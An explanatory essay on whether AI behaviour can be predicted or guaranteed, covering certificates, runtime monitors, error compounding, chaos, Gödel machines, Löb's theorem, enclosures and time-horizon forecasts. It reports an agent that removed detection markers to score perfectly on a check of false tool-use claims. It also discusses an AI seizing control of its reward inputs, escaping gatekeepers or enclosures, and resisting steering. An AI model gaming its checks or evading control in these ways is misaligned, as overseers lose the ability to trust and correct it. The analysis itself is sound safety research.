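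The number of variables is the main obstacle. With 100 divisions per variable, three variables give a million cells and ten give 10²⁰. Kong and colleagues use fewer cells by splitting only those that need it, but still reached their limit at five variables, which took almost 32 hours on a simple test system with no controller to train. An earlier method, from *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), ran out of memory with three variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports faster checking on graphics processors but says the same obstacle will probably arise for very large systems.

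For a system with ten variables, Kong and colleagues checked a million random states instead of every cell. This showed, with very high confidence, that the certificate's conditions fail on at most about 0.013% of states. But the promised probability of success follows only if the conditions also hold on those states, and the system might pass through them often.

### When the dynamics are wrong

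All these certificates take the equations of motion as given. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong, using the example of a robot that starts ten units from its target. At each step the robot moves 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 or slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4. Its distance to the target, V, falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that the robot arrives with probability 1.

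Now suppose there is a hill between the robot and the target. The hill makes slipping more likely, and at its steepest point, five units from the target, the robot is certain to slip. The robot can never get past that point, so the true probability that it reaches the target is zero, even though the theorem about flat ground still holds.

Giacobbe and colleagues built a monitor that tracks V while the system runs. The certificate only requires V to fall by a given amount on average, so a smaller fall on one step doesn't show that the certificate is invalid, and the monitor has to add up evidence over many steps. It does this by placing imaginary bets that V will fall by less than the required amount. If the certificate is valid, these bets can't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the monitor ever turns its initial stake of 1 into 20 is then at most 5%, so it raises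 the alarm at 20.

They tested three versions of the monitor on a standard controller they had weakened, with 50 runs for each setting. When they cut the controller's corrections by 20%, every version raised the alarm in every run, typically after 1,300 to 2,300 observations. When they cut them by 5%, the certificate was invalid at every step, but the three versions raised the alarm in only 19, 12 and 16 of the 50 runs. A fault this small may do no harm, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the equations are right. An alarm after 2,000 observations may also come too late for a vehicle that makes 100 observations a second.

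### A thousand steps at 99.9%

Nobody has equations of motion for an AI agent that is fixing software or booking travel, so these certificates don't apply to it. Forecasters often use a much cruder model, in which the agent has to get n steps right and fails at each one independently with probability ε. As in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for errors in a world model, its chance of success is then

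(1 − ε)^n.

An agent that is 99.9% reliable per step has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps. At 99% per step, the chance is about one in 23,000.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to reach a more optimistic conclusion, that a small improvement on short tests can mean a large improvement on long tasks. An agent with 99% per-step reliability has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer, whereas cutting the initial error tenfold in the logistic map adds only three or four steps.

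The formula assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors. Only 0.01% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the agent's chance of completing a 1,000-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in a few runs, more of the other runs succeed. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten and errs on 1% of its steps, but makes no errors on the other nine tasks. Its average error rate is 0.1%, but it completes about 90% of tasks of 1,000 steps. Correlation can also lower the success rate, because an early mistake may lead to later ones and prevent the agent from recovering.

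The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports measured departures from the formula in both directions. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to agents persisting in their mistakes.

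By contrast, the average for all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the formula applied to the average gives about 34%. Part of this difference arises because the average combines strong and weak models, but a forecast of the group's results using the formula would still have been too low.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) argue that the formula is particularly misleading when applied to individual tokens. In the studies they cite, only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. Reliability then depends on a few decisions. If a 10,000-token answer involves 20 decisions, each 99% reliable, it is right 82% of the time. If it instead depended on every token, each 99.9% reliable, its chance of being right would be about one in 22,000. This is a good argument against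 counting tokens, but it applies less well to agents, because a longer task usually requires more decisions.

### Different routes, often the same result

A single token can change everything that follows it. In a chess example from *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026), changing one token near the start of a model's answer changed its reasoning and switched its recommendation from a pawn move to a knight move. Across the positions tested, such changes typically altered the evaluation of the position after the recommended move by nearly the value of a pawn.

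An agent can amplify the difference further, because software turns its text into actions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different token may produce a different database query, and the agent reads the result before choosing its next step. The change may not show at first. *AgentDiff* (2026) reports that after certain rewordings of a task, an agent took the same first action, but from the second step onwards its reasoning drifted from the original.

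In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents vary between identical runs. They ran three models in two software frameworks on 500 real programming problems, ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in total. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. For each combination of model, framework and temperature, the highest and lowest of the ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

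Their results for individual problems are more encouraging for a forecaster. One agent, based on the model Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of problems on average. In five attempts, it would solve 49.1% of problems every time and 23.8% never, so all five attempts would have the same result for about 73% of problems. If every problem had been equally hard for it, that figure would have been only about 11%. Someone who knew the agent's record on a problem could often predict whether it would succeed, though not what it would write.

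*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mathematics problems. Changing only how the software grouped requests into batches, which alters the rounding, changed 10% to 22% of the answers from three reasoning models. All 132 changed answers were to problems where a model hit a length limit, and none changed among the 477 answers that the models finished within the limits both times. A smaller follow-up with a longer limit still found changes in 17% of one model's answers, so the rate for reasoning that runs to completion remains uncertain.

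Some researchers describe language models as chaotic in the technical sense. *Chaos in reason* (2026) measures Lyapunov exponents inside models by slightly altering their internal values and tracking the resulting difference. At temperature zero, though, many of these differences don't change the text, because they can affect which token is chosen only when the top candidates are nearly tied.

Training can also be sensitive to small changes. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that changing a model's weights by about one part in 100,000 at a sensitive moment changed 16.2% of its benchmark answers after 200 more training steps, while its average error stayed almost the same. A method of stabilising training reduced this sensitivity, cutting disagreement about the most likely next token from 35.7% to 0.83%, but it also increased average error.

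### Pinball and superintelligence

If long-term prediction is impossible in chaotic systems, an AI can't do it either. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one of a series of essays on this by the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round discs of radius R, at least a distance L apart. If two possible paths hit a disc a tiny distance d apart, they strike its curved surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths are at least 2L/R times as far apart when they reach the next disc. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows at least fivefold at every bounce. An initial uncertainty the size of an atom exceeds the radius of a disc after 12 bounces.

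Better cameras would help a little, but quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position and speed precisely enough to predict its path much further. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude that some abilities have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. They accept that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable, but point out that in some systems the statistics change unpredictably. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI causes a disaster by saying one thing to one person and correctly predicting every step in the long chain of events that follows.

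The mathematics is sound, but being unable to predict a system doesn't necessarily prevent someone from handling it well. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, so they rarely have to predict a chaotic bounce. A LessWrong commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that we can't infer how well anyone can play from the unpredictability of a table with no player. Another commenter, on the forum's discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argued that intelligence is mainly for steering events towards a goal, and that people cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes.

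The logistic map shows how much easier control can be than prediction. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, but any small deviation roughly doubles at each step. A controller that can measure x only to within 0.001 can predict it to within 0.1 for about six steps from one measurement. Suppose the controller instead waits until x comes close to 0.75, then nudges it back towards 0.75 before every step. Each nudge leaves a deviation of at most 0.001, which the map roughly doubles before the next nudge. The controller can therefore keep x within about 0.002 of 0.75 indefinitely, using nudges no larger than about 0.003.

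If the nudges stop, x can be 0.1 away within six steps. A participant in the LessWrong discussion said that chaotic systems in general stop behaving as intended once a controller loses contact with them. The limit in the AI Impacts essays therefore applies fully to a plan that someone sets in motion and leaves alone, such as the one in the story about one fateful remark, but much less to an AI that keeps watching and adjusting.

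People overseeing an AI agent can benefit from the same asymmetry if they observe and correct the agent faster than its errors grow. However, the logistic map doesn't counteract interventions. The same participant noted that another agent with its own feedback can compensate for a small intervention, and that it can make itself harder to steer by basing its choices on randomness that nobody else can influence.

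## Long-run forecasts for advanced AI

AI systems and their surroundings change over several years, unlike the fixed map that lets a controller keep a chaotic number near 0.75. Retraining changes a network's weights, and a theorem about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones. The system also changes the world that supplies its inputs. If a bank's AI blocks one kind of fraud, criminals try another, and payments stop looking like the ones in the tests. AI systems also increasingly help to build their successors, so the system people most want to predict may not exist yet.

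A guarantee could still reach that far if every system had to prove something about the next one before building it.

### A machine that proves its own improvements

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program acts in the world and another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the program itself and a utility function, which is typically the expected total of future rewards:

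u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here s is the machine's state, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's life.

1. It generates a possible rewrite together with an attempted proof.
2. It checks whether the proof establishes that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. If so, it makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

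The value of leaving the program unchanged includes the option of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but searching for longer would raise it to 115. The theorem the machine must prove before rewriting is then false, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its initial search method.

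Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber argues that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. But people often adopt improvements without proof, after trying them out.

The axioms also have to be true and describe what people want. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, a counter in the processor goes up by one as long as it doesn't overflow, the kind of condition that Bentley's proof left out. In another, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a particular pair of bits, which only outside inputs can change, is set to 11. A machine with that axiom might correctly prove that it would gain by taking control of whoever sends those inputs. A long series of proved improvements would therefore be a reason to expect more reward, but not to expect the behaviour the builders intended.

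### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor of the same kind. They called agents that can do this "tiling" agents, because each generation repeats the pattern of the last, like tiles on a floor.

Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving that it is safe in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. A is considering building B, an agent that would follow the same policy but think faster. A can't list B's future actions, because B will find proofs that A has not found, so A might try to reason about those actions without listing them.

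1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything B does will be safe.

The first step follows from B's design. A already relies on T, but it has to prove the second step within T, and Löb's theorem, from 1955, severely limits when that is possible. For any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if T proves S itself. So A can establish the second step for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe. If T could prove this kind of implication for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

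The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then S". Gödel had shown how to write such sentences in arithmetic. The proof assumes that T proves "if T proves S, then S".

1. Suppose T proves L. T is strong enough to check proofs, so it also proves that it proves L.
2. L amounts to "if T proves L, then S", so T can combine these two results and prove S.
3. By the assumption, S follows.
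4. This shows that if T proves L, then S. T can carry out the same reasoning, and its conclusion is L itself. So T really does prove L.
5. T therefore also proves that it proves L, and by combining these it proves S.

A can still approve B by checking every one of B's actions in advance, but then there is little point in building a cleverer successor. A Gödel machine has a similar problem when a rewrite keeps its proof searcher, because it has to trust theorems the searcher has not found yet.

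One way around the obstacle is to have B use T and give A a stronger theory, T plus the statement that whatever T proves is true. A can then trust B. But B also needs a stronger theory than its own successor, so a stack of 100 theories allows only about 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid this limit, but thought they had only partly solved the problem.

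Agents can also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to such agents. The paper also sketches results in which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties over time.

A third option is a gatekeeper, a fixed checker outside the agents that examines a proof for each of B's actions, so nobody has to trust B's reasoning in advance. This avoids Löb's obstacle completely, but only while people keep the checker in place and no successor finds a way to act without it.

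### Testing instead of proof

Self-improving systems in use today don't prove that their changes are useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests its changes instead. It starts with a coding agent, a language model plus the program that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive and has them modify their own code. It tests the new agents on programming problems and adds those that can still edit code to the archive. The archive includes mediocre agents because their descendants are sometimes excellent.

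The system raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model's weights stayed the same, so all of the gain came from changes to the surrounding code.

These results are impressive, but an agent can score well on a test without having the property that the test is meant to measure. In one experiment, researchers scored agents on whether they avoided falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims. A Gödel machine with a badly chosen utility function could make the same kind of change and prove that it was an improvement by that function.

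An agent's test scores are also a poor guide to how later generations will perform. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's scores on coding benchmarks don't match its ability to improve itself, so their method judges an agent by its whole line of descendants.

In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, people fixed how the system managed the archive and chose parents, and the agents could not change either. Newer systems can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, so the version that finishes a job may differ from the one that started it. A guarantee that lasts for many generations requires some part of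 the system to stay the same, and these designs leave fewer parts fixed.

### Knowing who will win

A person playing chess against a leading program can be almost certain of losing but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and others argue more generally that people can foresee the outcome a superior agent will bring about without foreseeing how it will get there. Agents that build cleverer successors would have to reason about them in the same way. The LessWrong page *Tiling agents* links this topic to "Vingean reflection", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

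Predicting that a strong chess program will win depends on knowing the program's goal. If someone had secretly trained it to make games last as long as possible, its strength would be no reason to expect a quick win. The goal of chess is in the rules, but a language model's goals, if it has any stable ones, come from training, and nobody can reliably read them from its weights. Someone who forecasts that a superintelligence will achieve its goals still has to work out what those goals are.

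The prediction also depends on the agent being strong against the particular opponent it faces. KataGo had a clear goal and was far stronger than any human, but it lost almost every game to an adversary that amateurs could beat.

seL4's integrity theorem has the opposite strengths, since it holds whatever a program's goals are but is no help in predicting what the program will achieve.

### Trends in task length

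The best-known forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H₀ · 2^(t/d).

A five-hour horizon would grow to 20 hours in a year if it doubled every six months, and to 40 hours if it doubled every four months.

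*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly such a forecast can fail. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that were long enough. By March Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

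The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. With a doubling time of four months, that would shift the date of any milestone by about five months, which matters much less in a forecast for 2040 than in one for next year.

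A harder problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the rate above. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the extrapolation, so the gap may be widening.

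In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

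### Models of automated research

Some forecasters model a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Whether this leads to explosive progress depends on whether research speeds up faster than improvements become harder to find.

Suppose the first doubling of AI's capability takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and any number of them fit into five years. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, ten doublings take about 16 years. These cases are hard to tell apart after only one or two roughly measured doublings.

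The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

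The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

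Forecasts made by several methods mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same METR estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, and one error could affect many of them.

### How earlier forecasts fared

The same group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on a version of SWE-bench would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

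During 2026 the group's errors went the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, including that nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to automated coding. The group therefore added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Even so, their most aggressive forecast that August gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred from METR's report three months later. Either their model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high.

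People outside the group have also changed their forecasts. In 2025, the researcher Ege Erdil recorded a podcast titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, and his median for full automation is now 2040. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Changing one's mind on new evidence is reasonable, but forecasts that move by a decade in under two years are a weak basis for decisions that assume a particular date.

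### November 2026

Forecasters who had much the same public evidence still disagreed widely in November. Patel set out the case for advanced AI arriving soon in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He also interviewed Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), and brought together Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan gave no date in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

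| Forecaster | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Christiano | About a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, if developers do not slow down |
| Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert |
| Patel | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
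| Erdil | About a 20% chance of the explosion that Kokotajlo expects, and a median of 2040 for full automation |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Rapid gains in capability, but people and organisations will set the pace of change in society |

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI's success on problems with checkable answers will carry over to research. Patel thinks it will. AI has advanced very fast in mathematics, and he argues that it is even better suited to AI research, because companies mainly want training methods that work and can test them by experiment. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them.

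Erdil doesn't think the evidence shows that a feedback loop of better software alone, with a fixed stock of computers, would keep speeding up research for long. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years but doubts that this will make them dramatically different in nature.

These forecasts rest on benchmark scores, company surveys and personal judgement, and none rests on a proved property of an AI system. Patel cites a theorem that an AI found, the solution of a Millennium Prize problem, but the theorem is about fluids. The AI's success in finding it is an observation about AI, like a test score. The forecasts with the shortest timelines also assume that nobody slows development down, though the people making them hope that somebody will.

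### Where a proof could help

Proofs could support long-run forecasts by limiting what future systems can do. Each kind of limit depends on an assumption about people as well as a theorem.

Limits on AI can be built into hardware. Suppose engineers prove that a chip stops working unless a regulator renews its licence, and regulators use this to cap the size of training runs. The proof doesn't depend on what software the chip runs, so retraining a model can't invalidate it. But if better methods halve the computation needed each year, then after three years a run of the same size achieves what once took eight times as much computation. Any forecast that the cap will hold back AI capabilities also depends on every major manufacturer fitting the lock, governments stopping anyone from making chips without it, and existing chips being too few to matter.

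Developers could instead preserve an invariant across versions by running each one inside the same verified enclosure, with no permission to change the enclosure or its own access rights. A proof about one set of weights can't do this. If each version starts inside the enclosure and cannot alter it, the next one starts inside it too. This proof by induction doesn't require trusting the AI's reasoning, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. It does assume that developers never move a model out or widen its permissions to get more work from it. If the enclosure has a 98% chance of staying intact through each release, it has only about a 55% chance of staying intact through 30.

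Results in complexity theory and cryptography can set limits even on AI systems that nobody has designed yet. For example, if people encrypt a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once, every message of that length fits the coded text equally well, so no AI, however intelligent, can recover the original from the coded text alone. This assumes that the key stays secret, and an AI that can persuade a clerk to reveal it doesn't need to break the code. Most everyday encryption is also less certain, because it relies on problems that experts believe are hard but have not proved to be. Rice's theorem and the limits that chaos puts on prediction also rule out some feats for any AI, but they leave most dangerous ones possible.

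### Restricting the future

If every powerful AI system ran inside an enclosure verified to stop it from changing a certain file, a forecast that none of them would change that file would be as reliable for 2040 as for 2027. Making the forecast would not require knowing when superintelligence will arrive or what goals the systems have. Universal adoption is more plausible than it sounds, because few companies can train leading models and all of them need huge numbers of advanced chips.

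AI is making proofs much easier to produce. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker also gives AI systems feedback during training that is much harder to game than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Rivals may also be able to show that they comply without revealing their secrets. Ammann points to research on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. If these proofs worked for AI, a company could offer a regulator stronger evidence than the redacted report that METR was able to publish.

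Competition is the main reason to doubt that any of this will happen in time. If ten companies can build a dangerous system and each has an independent 90% chance of using a gatekeeper, the chance that all ten use one is about 35%, and a single company without one may determine the outcome. ARIA itself now doubts that countries will agree on gatekeepers soon enough. Christiano fears that if a company delays a very powerful model for safety, someone might steal it, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A thief would have no reason to keep the model enclosed. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available in any case.

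The argument from competition is stronger for now, because many companies are already racing to develop advanced AI and nobody has shown that a gatekeeper works for a powerful general-purpose system. But it applies mainly to guarantees that restrict AI systems, which need nearly every developer to take part. A guarantee that protects a target, such as a verified firewall around a power grid, needs only the target's owner to take part and works equally well whether or not the attacker's AI has a gatekeeper. The attacker can still try to bribe an engineer, however.
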